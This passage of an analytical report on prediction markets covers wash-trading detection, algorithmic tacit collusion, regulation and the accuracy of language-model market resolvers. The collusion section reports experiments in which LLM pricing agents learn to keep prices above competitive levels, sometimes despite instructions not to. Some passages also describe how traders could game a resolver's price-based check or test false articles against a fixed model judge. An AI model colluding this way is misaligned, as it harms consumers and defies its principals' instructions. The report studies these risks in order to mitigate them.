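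Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate also comes from venues that did not allow very large positions. PredictIt, for example, still capped positions at $3,500 per market in 2025, whereas some newer platforms allow positions worth millions.

### Wash trading

A wash trade is a sham trade that leaves nobody with a different position, usually because the same person controls both sides. It makes a market look busier than it is. Wash trading was easier on Polymarket because its main market didn't verify users' identities and trades were free until January 2026. Users also had reasons to do it. They expected a token giveaway that would reward those who had traded most, and extra volume could move a market up the home page, which ranks markets by their volume over the past 24 hours.

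*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes trading patterns that only software could plausibly produce. In a market on US job growth, 95 contracts passed from wallet to wallet every 10 to 14 seconds at the same price. In a market on Germany's next government, one account sold 12,000 contracts to three wallets and bought them back, then did the same with new partners, 280 times in several hours. The contracts cost 0.1 or 0.2 cents, so each round needed only about $24, but the account's trades added up to 6.7 million contracts. The 1,811 wallets it traded with in this market and a similar one had all been created within an 18-minute period.

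Honest market makers also open and close positions quickly, so researchers need a way to tell them apart from wash traders. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) flags immediate round trips, in which a wallet trades with itself or two wallets trade and then swap roles in the same market within about four minutes. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, so nearly all of the flagged trades must be swaps. Dubach calls the result a lower bound. The rule would miss the batch of 95 contracts, for instance, because each wallet passed it to a new wallet.

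Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, measure how concentrated each buyer's trading partners are. They square each partner's share of the buyer's trading and add up the squares. A buyer with one partner scores 1, and a buyer who trades equally with 100 partners scores 0.01. They exclude buyers who score 0.5 or more. This cutoff excludes some innocent buyers, because anyone who has made a single purchase from a single seller scores 1. It also misses operators who spread their trades across hundreds of wallets.

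Sirolly and colleagues score each wallet on how consistently it closes its positions and on how its trading partners score. A wallet's starting score is the share of its trading in markets where it closed a position. The algorithm then repeatedly resets the score to the average of the starting score and the partners' mean score, which is weighted by how much each partner traded with the wallet. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. A market maker who always closes positions, but whose customers' scores average 0.3, gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The algorithm flags a trade if both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market.

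| Study | Period | Suspect share |
|---|---|---|
| Dubach | 28 days, February–March 2026 | 0.97% in the median of 600 markets, 22.2% in the highest |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | November 2022–March 2026 | 3.9% of dollars, 17.7% of wallets |
| Sirolly and colleagues | November 2022–October 2025 | 24.2% of contracts, 14% of wallets |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Wash traders prefer very cheap contracts, which let them trade many contracts for little money. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election traded 326.5 million contracts for only $2.6 million, and the network method flags 98.5% of those contracts. Wash trading can therefore make up a much higher share of contracts than of dollars. The median market is also a poor guide to the total, because the network method flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets.

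The estimates also depend on the period. The network estimate peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. Dubach's data come from after Polymarket began charging fees, which make wash trading more expensive. When Sirolly and colleagues counted only pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions with each other within three minutes, a rule close to Dubach's, they flagged 7.5% of contracts and 6% of dollars. The wider network search flagged roughly three times that share of contracts. Even similar rules give quite different figures for different periods and samples.

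None of these figures can be checked against a list of known wash trades. The network method didn't flag the account that traded 6.7 million contracts in the German market. It also found nothing in the three largest markets, all on the 2024 US presidential election, although the research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that about a third of the trading in the presidential market was sham. Statistical tests that work without wallet records are no more reliable. *Direct evidence of bitcoin wash trading* warns that some of them can lead to opposite conclusions.

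*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that Kalshi's public trade reports don't identify users, so outside researchers can't repeat this work there. Kalshi knows who its customers are, so it can look for such patterns itself.

Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the network study, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. An agent that gives prices more weight when volume is high could therefore rely too heavily on the price in a market with little real trading. Sham trades also inflate estimates of how much of Polymarket's trading is automated.

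### How algorithms learn not to compete

Suppose two market makers each offer to buy drug X contracts at 39 cents and sell at 41. If both moved to 35 and 45, they would earn 10 cents instead of 2 on each contract they bought and resold. If they agreed to do this, they would be forming a cartel. In tacit collusion, they keep the gap between their buying and selling prices wide without communicating, because each expects the other to retaliate if it offers better prices.

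Whether this works depends on how heavily the two traders weigh future profits. Say each earns $10 a day with wide quotes, $18 on the day it undercuts the other, and $4 a day once both compete. If a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today, keeping quotes wide is worth 10/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping quotes wide is worth more if δ is above 8/14, or about 0.57.

An algorithm can discover this by trial and error. In Q-learning, a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices everyone charged last time. It occasionally tries a random price and updates the table with the result. If its rivals respond to price cuts with cuts of their own, the program learns that undercutting them doesn't pay.

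In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then all of the programs gradually raised their prices again. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that the result also held with unequal costs, random demand and different numbers of firms.

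Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji extended the idea to financial trading. Their simulated traders had private information about a security's value and used reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The traders earned more than they would have under competition, in some conditions because they learned to retaliate and in others because they all learned the same overly cautious habits. Either way, they traded less aggressively on their information, so prices reflected less of it. Less informative prices would do more damage in a prediction market than wide quotes alone, because people use the prices as forecasts.

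Language models don't have to learn how competition works from scratch, because their training data include textbooks on it. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, repeatedly set prices. The agents saw their own sales and profits but not the formula for demand. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price, and their written reasoning stressed avoiding price wars. Two agents whose goal was only immediate profit charged the competitive price.

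Such reasoning seems to affect what the agents charge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that prices rose significantly when researchers inserted worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), even a small version of DeepSeek-R1 learned to collude over 300 rounds after starting near the competitive price. If anything, adding random noise made the collusion worse.

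It is less clear whether instructions can prevent collusion. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning agents collude even when told not to, but Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions influenced GPT-5-mini.

Collusion weakened when the agents differed in their goals, information or design:

| Agents in the pricing game of Keppo and colleagues | Price above competitive level |
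|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more access to past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most Polymarket contracts probably have too many market makers for this kind of collusion. Dubach calculates that standing offers in the median market were as widely distributed as if 32 wallets had each supplied an equal share. In the most concentrated market, the equivalent was about three. These figures may overstate the number of independent market makers, because one person can run several wallets and many operators may use the same language model. Collusion is also somewhat harder to sustain in prediction markets because any trader can undercut the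 market makers with a limit order, and a contract's deadline limits how long they can retaliate. However, market makers who meet again in other contracts can still punish each other there.

None of these experiments took place in a prediction market, and they don't show that agents collude in one. The closest field evidence is a 2024 study of petrol stations, in which Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. On prediction markets, wide quotes alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because market makers also widen them to protect themselves from better-informed traders.

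### What venues and the CFTC require

US law bans wash trading, which the CFTC defines as trading to give the appearance of purchases and sales without taking market risk or changing one's position. The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation and to monitor trading for abuse. The Act allows automated trading, but under rules the CFTC adopted in 2020, exchanges must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, including those placed by programs.

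Kalshi verifies its customers' identities and sets position limits for each contract. When it opened trading on the 2024 presidential election, it advertised a limit of $7 million per contract for individuals and $100 million for eligible firms. Polymarket's blockchain market, by contrast, lets people trade under pseudonyms and has no binding limit per trader.

Smart and colleagues recommend limiting the size of orders in election markets where authorities can enforce the limits. Enforcement depends on knowing who is trading. If the market on drug X had a $500 limit per account, the manipulator with $7,500 could get around it by opening 15 wallets, which a program can do in seconds. On an exchange that checks identities, the manipulator would need 14 accomplices.

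Tacit collusion is harder to regulate because there may be no agreement for investigators to find. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting data-sharing between competitors and encouraging them to use different algorithms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that AI agents should have to be certified before they make market decisions.

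## How accurately a language model resolves markets

In published tests, the better resolvers built on language models gave the accepted answer to about 80% to 95% of questions. They did best on sports results and prices, which a simple program can often look up, and worst on questions that require interpretation. Even at 95% accuracy, a resolver that settled 10,000 contracts on its own would pay the wrong side about 500 times.

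### From the rules to a proposed answer

An automated resolver for the drug X contract would go through five steps:

1. It restates the question with explicit dates and conditions: does the regulator's register show a marketing approval for drug X dated 30 June or earlier?
2. It searches the web and collects the pages it finds.
3. It extracts the relevant fact and writes out its reasoning.
4. It answers Yes, No or "too early".
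5. It posts the answer with a bond and waits to see whether anyone disputes it.

The resolver can make mistakes before it has to decide whether a conditional approval counts. The original listing may not contain all the rules, because Polymarket sometimes publishes clarifications after trading has begun and expects proposers to take them into account. If the register's website doesn't load, the resolver may rely on a news report that says only "approved". And if the regulator takes a few days to update the register, the resolver should answer "too early" rather than No when the entry is missing on 29 June.

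Kota found similar mistakes when he gave three models the same ten or so sources for each of 1,189 Kalshi questions. All three wrongly answered No when asked whether Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, because their sources listed other hosts and didn't mention him. They also wrongly answered No when asked whether the S&P 500 had risen above 6,699.99. Their sources contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of a report as evidence that the index hadn't risen that far.

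Those models had to choose between Yes and No. A resolver also needs an option for insufficient evidence, and "too early" only partly serves that purpose. In the S&P case, the event had already happened, so the resolver needed better sources rather than more time.

Models can also misread the rules. Another question asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One of Kota's models looked for a performer called Star and answered No.

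### The Chainlink Labs study

*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports a test of a Chainlink Labs resolver on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The resolver used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first three steps and then gave an answer. It searched with services such as the AI search engine Perplexity, but downloaded the full text of the pages they cited instead of relying on excerpts.

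The resolver matched Polymarket's outcome in 89.3% of cases. It scored 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrencies and 84.3% on politics, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of subjects. If it scored about 85% on everything other than sports, roughly three in ten of the markets were about sports. With the same accuracy on each subject, it would score about 97% overall on a platform where sports made up 85% of the markets.

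The accuracy on politics is less impressive than it seems because about 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets resolve No. A program that always answered No would be right about three times in four, although the share of No resolutions may differ in this sample.

Most of the resolver's difficulties were with questions involving time, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or whether an interest-rate rise came before or after a report on economic growth. Journalists rarely count posts or list events in exact order, so the resolver had to piece the answer together from several pages. Vass and colleagues report that restating questions with explicit dates improved accuracy, but they don't say by how much.

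Three features of the study probably made the resolver look more accurate than it would be in use. Every market had more than $100,000 in trading, and Kota points out that such markets get plenty of news coverage. He also notes that Vass and colleagues didn't exclude questions whose answers might have been in GPT-4o's training data. Finally, the study doesn't describe a date limit on the pages, so the resolver may have read accounts written long after the event, whereas a working resolver usually has to answer within hours.

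Kota took more care over this, using only markets that closed after 1 May 2025, when the models' training data had already ended. His search tool also excluded documents published more than a day after the resolution date. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering No. The highest score by any single model was 92% for sports, 76% for politics and 62% for questions about companies. Kota's models read excerpts instead of full pages, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Even so, his figures are probably a better guide to accuracy on new questions.

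### Three accuracy figures for one bot

UMA, the protocol that settles Polymarket's blockchain markets, has built a resolver called the Optimistic Truth Bot. Kota puts its accuracy at about 90% in one place and about 78% in another, both figures from UMA. UMA (2025) announced the bot as "achieving upwards of 90% accuracy" without defining that figure. The same announcement later gives about 78% for all types of market and 95% for markets that resolved Yes or No, leaving out those that resolved 50–50 or "too early". The 90% claim probably refers to the 95% figure.

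UMA's definition doesn't fully explain the gap between 78% and 95%. Even if the bot got every excluded market wrong, those markets would have to make up at least 18% of the total. But UMA also reports that people dispute fewer than 2% of proposals, so "too early" can't have been the correct answer nearly that often, even though most disputes are about timing. The bot must have answered "too early" for many markets that later resolved Yes or No, and UMA also attributes the gap to the bot's caution.

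On this reading, the bot gave a definite answer for about 82% of markets and was right on 95% of those. Out of 10,000 markets, it would get about 7,800 right and 410 wrong, and postpone the other 1,790. A postponed market is a nuisance but doesn't pay anyone the wrong amount, so it makes sense to count postponements and wrong answers separately.

The bot was right on 99.3% of sports and asset-price markets, but much of that success comes from ordinary data feeds. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025), an earlier prototype was right only about 60% of the time, mainly because it couldn't retrieve reliable data. In the current version, a "router" sends each question to one of two "solvers", or to both if it is unsure. One solver searches the web through Perplexity. The other runs a short program that gets a price from the crypto exchange Binance or a score from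 a sports data service.

For markets on how often a politician will say a certain word, the language model was right 72% of the time, even excluding the "too early" cases. It has to find the right recording and a usable transcript before it can count the word.

UMA compares the bot with human proposers, whose answers go undisputed 98.2% of the time. That rate only approximates accuracy, because an undisputed answer can still be wrong. The human proposers also helped the bot, because it starts work only after someone has proposed an outcome, when the event is usually over and the evidence is available.

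### A check that traders can move

The last part of the bot, an "overseer", reviews each answer. It marks an answer as unsafe if Polymarket's live price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome (UMA, 2025). The bot then tries again with feedback on what went wrong. After four failed attempts, it answers "too early", waits five minutes and starts over.

The check is useful against simple errors. If a faulty sports feed reports the wrong winner while traders who watched the match price the real winner at 99 cents, the overseer will catch the mistake.

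But this check makes the resolution depend partly on the price, which is supposed to depend on the resolution. Suppose the register shows a full approval for drug X and the bot correctly answers Yes. A trader who holds No contracts could block that answer by pushing Yes down to 15 cents. If everyone follows the Kelly rule, and the other traders have $30,000 and put Yes at 85%, the trader would need to have about $140,000 and bet all of it on No. In a neglected market where the other traders have only $500, about $2,300 would be enough.

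Blocking the correct answer gives the manipulator more time, though it doesn't by itself produce a wrong answer. A model may also change its answer on the next attempt if its input shows that the market contradicts it.

Honest traders can cause the same problem. If most of them misread the rules on conditional approvals, the check will block a resolver that reads the rules correctly. The price also isn't independent of the bot's answer, because Polymarket has shown its customers summaries from Perplexity, which the bot uses for its own searches. A mistake in Perplexity's results could therefore affect both the price and the answer.

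The price check also makes the 95% figure harder to interpret, because an answer that the market strongly contradicts can end up as "too early", which the figure apparently leaves out. The figure therefore covers answers that traders already found plausible. To measure how well the model reads evidence, UMA would have to report the model's accuracy without the check.

UMA was also considering a version that starts work when the price crosses a threshold, instead of waiting for a person to propose an outcome. Traders could then influence when the bot answers as well as what it answers. None of this had affected a payout at the time, because the bot only published recommendations.

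### Agreeing with UMA on disputed markets

Wen and colleagues tested five models on harder cases, using 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once and had since resolved. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers used its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final decision in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Qwen Max (89.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (88.0%) were so close that the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o agreed in 78% of cases, and a version of it designed for web search agreed in only 71%.

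The models also differed in consistency. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets, while GPT-4o did so in 64%. A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, however. The search version of GPT-4o was more consistent than the ordinary one but agreed with UMA less often.

These disputed markets may have been easier to resolve than they sound. UMA says that more than 80% of disputes are about whether someone proposed an outcome too early, and the correct outcome in those markets may be obvious once the event is over. Not all of these markets went to a vote either, because a single dispute leads only to a new proposal.

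When a market went to a vote, a model that agrees with the result may share the voters' mistakes. If UMA was wrong in 5% of the 259 markets, the best model could have been right in 85% to 95%, depending on whether it made the same errors. In the dispute over President Zelenskyy's jacket, a model that agreed with the many people who called it a suit would have been counted as wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt some of the votes. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* carries a Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of UMA votes, which found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in nearly one in five disputes. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. UMA also penalises voters in the minority, so voters have an incentive to vote as they expect others to, even if they read the rules differently. A spokesman for the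 foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

A better test would have independent experts apply the written rules without seeing the vote. Some questions would still have no clear answer, but the test would show whether the models agree with UMA because both are right.

Later information may also have helped the models. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but the search tool still returns later pages. A model has to read at least an excerpt of a page before it can judge whether to ignore it, and by then it may have seen the result. Wen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

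A date filter in the search tool, like Kota's, is safer because it removes most later pages before the model sees them. The audit of Google's date filter showed that this still isn't reliable. UMA's bot avoids the problem because it answers before the market has resolved.

### Predicting which markets will cause trouble

A platform could use models more safely if it knew in advance which markets would end in a dispute and left those to people. The models Wen and colleagues tested were little help in predicting disputes. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified 34% of the disputed markets from their rules and wrongly flagged 20% of the others.

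The test set contained equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, but real disputes are rare. At the 0.4% rate that Wen and colleagues found on Polymarket, 40 of every 10,000 markets would be disputed. The model would flag about 1,990 markets and catch 14 of the 40 disputed ones.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules isn't decisive. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the models may have missed ambiguities that an experienced trader would have noticed, such as the lack of a rule on conditional approvals.

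### Questions that models write for themselves

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch describe a system in which language models write forecasting questions and later resolve them. They used the questions to test forecasters, so no money depended on the answers.

The system drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other model-based agents then checked each one for quality and ambiguity, and for whether a program could resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained. Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, and when the three disagreed, a different model resolved the question.

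An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. In two, the system had chosen the wrong side, and in the other two it had answered a question that it should have cancelled because the required data weren't available. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Gemini alone would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues found that it tended to accept excerpts in Google's search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. For drug X, that could mean settling the contract based on a headline even though the rules name the register as the source.

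This is better than Kota's 82%, but the task was easier. The system kept only about one question in ten, and only if another agent was very certain that a program could resolve it. It also answered at least two weeks after each question's deadline, when most of the reporting had settled, while real markets have to be resolved sooner.

Still, the result suggests that writing clearer questions may reduce errors as much as building a better resolver. A model that writes, checks and resolves a question may miss an ambiguity if it interprets the question the same way each time, so some human review seems worthwhile. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, which is expensive across thousands of small markets but affordable when a single market has millions of dollars at stake.

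### Wrong payouts per 10,000 contracts

If a resolver settles contracts without human checks, the expected number of wrong payouts is its error rate times the number of contracts. The table treats each study's reference answers as correct and counts each listed contract once, however many people hold it.

| Resolver and type of question | Wrong payouts per 10,000 contracts |
|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues, sports | 30 |
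| Bosse and colleagues, questions written by models | 490 (160–980) |
| UMA's bot, when it answers Yes or No | 500 |
| Vass and colleagues, all subjects | 1,070 |
| Vass and colleagues, politics | 1,570 |
| Kota's best single model, all subjects | 1,760 |

A challenge period reduces these numbers. If people successfully dispute a share d of the wrong answers, a resolver with error rate e causes 10,000 × e × (1 − d) wrong payouts. At an error rate of 10.7%, successfully disputing nine in ten wrong answers would leave 107 wrong payouts. That would take over 960 successful disputes, but people currently dispute about 180 of every 10,000 proposals on UMA.

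They are also less likely to catch errors in small markets. Someone with $50 at stake has little reason to put up a $750 bond, even with a good chance of getting it back. Vass and colleagues' sample contains only large markets, so it provides little evidence about small ones, where an error would be most likely to go unnoticed. UMA lists how to encourage people to challenge an AI's proposals as an open question.

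Using a model only for disputed markets would produce far fewer errors. The best model in Wen and colleagues' test agreed with UMA's decision 89.58% of the time, so if 40 of every 10,000 markets were disputed, it would disagree with UMA on about four of them. But each of those errors could be expensive, because the disputed events in their data averaged $1.7 million in trading.

Errors would affect prices before any contract resolved. Suppose an event has probability q and the resolver picks the wrong side with probability e, regardless of the outcome. The contract then pays out with probability q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. With a 5% error rate, a contract on a certain event would be worth 95 cents and one on an impossible event 5 cents. The Drug X contract would rise only from 40 to 41 cents, but prices would no longer separate a 1% risk from a 5% risk very well.

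### Current use

On the largest venues, people (Kalshi's staff, Polymarket's Markets Team and UMA's token holders) still have the final say on questions that require interpretation. UMA says its goal is a system in which AI proposes and humans decide. As of July 2025, its bot was running alongside the human proposers and posting its answers on X.

To propose on Polymarket's restricted markets, the bot would have to meet the same UMA requirement as anyone else, which is at least five proposals in six months with 95% accuracy. A bot that was right 78% of the time would eventually fail that test, although it would have a 29% chance of getting its first five proposals right. If it proposed only when it had a definite answer, its accuracy would be about 95%.

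Other companies want to automate more of the process. Chainlink's *The Mechanics of a Prediction Market Oracle* reports that Chainlink and Polymarket, which already work together on price markets, are exploring ways to settle more subjective questions. Chaos Labs' *Chaos Proofs Oracles* describes a system in which language models extract the outcome from text and several computers must agree on it. Chainlink's *Quantish Oracle* describes a project that settles its own markets by combining prices from Polymarket, Kalshi and a third platform with an AI check. If the project relies on those prices to decide outcomes, it has the same circularity as UMA's price check.

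a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* goes further and proposes that a language model act as the judge. The market's creator would record the exact model, prompt and permitted sources on the blockchain before trading began. Nobody could change the rules later, and the judge would have no money on the outcome. a16z crypto, an investment firm, accepts that the model would make mistakes but argues that traders could allow for them if the mistakes were predictable.

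Recording the model and the prompt doesn't make the answer fully predictable. GPT-4o gave different answers to the same question in about a third of Wen and colleagues' markets, so the creator would also have to fix the model's random choices. A manipulator could run the recorded model in private to test which false articles change its answer. A company that hosts the model may also withdraw that version before a long-running contract ends.

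The blockchain also can't guarantee that the evidence is correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that technical safeguards can prove that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that the website was right.

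## Combining several models: votes, debate and referral to people

A platform could ask several models to resolve each contract, so that the others can outvote one that makes a mistake. If their mistakes were independent, three models that are each right 82% of the time would be right 91% of the time by majority vote. When Kota tried this on Kalshi questions, the best vote gained only about one percentage point over the best single model, because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. A version with debate did worse than any of the models alone, although the debate itself probably wasn't the cause. Disagreement between the models was more useful as a sign that a person should check the question.

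### What a majority vote should gain

Suppose three models decide whether drug X was approved, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three models are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly one of them is wrong. Any of the three could be the one that is wrong, so this adds 3p²(1 − p). The majority's accuracy is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

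At p = 0.82, this comes to 0.551 + 0.363, or about 91%. The gain over a single model is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. For example, a majority vote of three models that are each right 40% of the time would be right only 35% of the time.

For this reason, a mix of easy and hard questions can remove most of the gain from voting. Suppose the models are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which averages 82%. Voting raises their accuracy to 99% on the easy questions but lowers it to 22% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises only to 84%. The models fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them, not because they have copied each other. Error correlation measures this tendency, from 0 if the models' mistakes are unrelated to 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions.

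### Three models and 1,189 questions

Kota gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model the same sources for each question. It is unclear which OpenAI model he used, because he names GPT-5 Nano in the text of his study but GPT-4o in the tables. Each model answered Yes or No and stated its confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to answers with higher stated confidence.

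| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| Simple majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Majority vote after debate | 76.11% |

Error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, for example, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Counting how many of the three models were right on each question shows how this affected the vote. The observed counts below are calculated from Kota's figures for unanimous and split votes.

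| Models that were right | Questions expected if errors were independent | Questions observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 656 | 864 |
| Two | 432 | 122 |
| One | 95 | 89 |
| None | 7 | 114 |

A vote among the three models beats the average model only on questions where two of them are right, and does worse where only one is. Each of these questions shifts the comparison by a third of a correct answer. Two models were right on 122 questions and only one on 89, so the vote's lead was (122 − 89)/3 = 11 questions, or 0.9 percentage points. If the models' errors had been independent, the lead would have been 112 questions. All three models were wrong on another 114 questions, where no way of counting their votes could have produced the right answer.

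Kota calls the weighted vote's gain over DeepSeek significant but doesn't report a test of it. The vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek. Judging by the published error correlations, the two gave different answers on only about 36 to 52 questions, so the p-value is roughly 0.07 to 0.13. The evidence for a gain is weaker still because the questions come from only 703 markets. For example, a market on which company will go public becomes a separate question for each company.

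### Five kinds of error

Kota sorts the errors into five types.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: the sources lack the answer | The question about Glen Powell hosting *Saturday Night Live* |
| Temporal reasoning error: the models draw the wrong conclusion from the dates of the sources | The S&P 500 question, for which the models had only old forecasts |
| Hallucination: a model invents a fact or a rule | The question about the word "Star", which one model took for a performer's name |
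| Shared bias: all the models misread the evidence in the same way | All three answered No to a question about cuts to Medicaid |
| Persuasive error propagation: a model talks others into a wrong answer | Kota gives no single question, but the OpenAI model dropped 26 correct answers after reading the other models' arguments |

The Medicaid question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from the program, which provides public health insurance to low-income Americans. The sources put the cuts in the House version at about $625 billion and suggested that the Senate version would add more than $200 billion to that. All three models inferred that the total would probably pass the threshold, but they still answered No because no source reported that the bill had become law.

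This could equally count as a retrieval failure. The rules required the bill to become law, so the models were right to look for confirmation, but they needed a source that provided it. Missing evidence explains most of the examples, and adding another model that reads the same sources won't help. Kota gave the models the same sources to compare their reasoning without differences in their searches. His error correlations therefore reflect gaps in the evidence as well as similarities between the models.

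Models make similar mistakes even without shared sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing all three of Kota's models with better ones would therefore probably make each vote more accurate but reduce the benefit of combining them.

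Larger panels have the same limit. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging other models' answers were worth about 2.2 votes, and that going beyond five models added almost nothing. By this formula, Kota's three models were worth about 1.4 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total to 1.7.

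A vote can also do worse than the best model on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were sometimes outvoted. On Kota's 80 election questions, the best single model scored 95.0% and the weighted vote 91.3%, but on politics the weighted vote beat the best single model by 3.2 points.

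Kota suggests giving each model more weight in the categories where it has done well. This is sensible in principle, but the gap on elections is only three questions, so weights based on it could easily reflect luck.

### Did the models talk each other out of the right answers?

In the debate version, each model first answered alone. It then read the other two models' answers and reasoning, and could change its own answer before the final vote. Of the 1,170 questions that both versions completed, 117 were answered correctly only without debate, and 37 only with debate. Kota concludes that confidently wrong models persuaded others to give up correct answers.

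His own figures don't support this explanation. The three models gave 3,567 answers and changed 88 of them. They replaced 45 correct answers with wrong ones and 43 wrong answers with correct ones, for a net loss of two. The OpenAI model lost ten correct answers overall and DeepSeek gained six, which implies that Llama gained two.

Undoing these changes shows that, before the debate, the OpenAI model was about 75% accurate and the others were each about 76%. These figures are already five to seven points below the same models' scores in the single-model tests.

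The debate version made 81 more mistakes than the simple majority vote, and the questions on which all three models agreed from the start account for the entire gap. In the voting version, the models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.34% of them. In the first round of the debate version, they agreed on 1,002 but were right on only 80.24%, which means 84 more unanimous mistakes. Persuasion would explain only 45 of the 81 extra mistakes even if each of the 45 changes for the worse had lost the panel a correct answer and none of the 43 improvements had helped.

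Differences between the prompts are a more likely cause. Kota describes the first round as identical to the voting version, but the prompts in his appendix differ. The debate prompt told the models to use only the evidence provided, described the sources as reputable, and asked for detailed step-by-step reasoning. A model that reads "only" strictly might answer "No" more often when the sources don't explicitly confirm an event, and one that assumes every source is reputable might trust a weak one. Nobody has tested whether the instructions had these effects. The confusion over the OpenAI model can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek and Llama also became less accurate.

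A fair test would start the debate from the answers in the voting version. It would also need a different prompt for the second round. Kota told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error or had overlooked evidence, which probably explains why they changed so few. The experiment shows that a very cautious debate made almost no difference, but it provides little evidence about a freer one.

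Debate may have made the answers less consistent. The debate version got some questions right and others wrong in 18.5% of the markets that contributed more than one question, compared with 13.8% for the voting version. The lower accuracy in the first round could have caused this difference too. Such mixed results could make two related contracts pay out in ways that contradict each other.

### Debate with the same evidence

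Other experiments also suggest that models gain little from debating the same evidence. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five small models on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic and medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a simple vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Most of the benefit attributed to debate came from having several answers to vote on.

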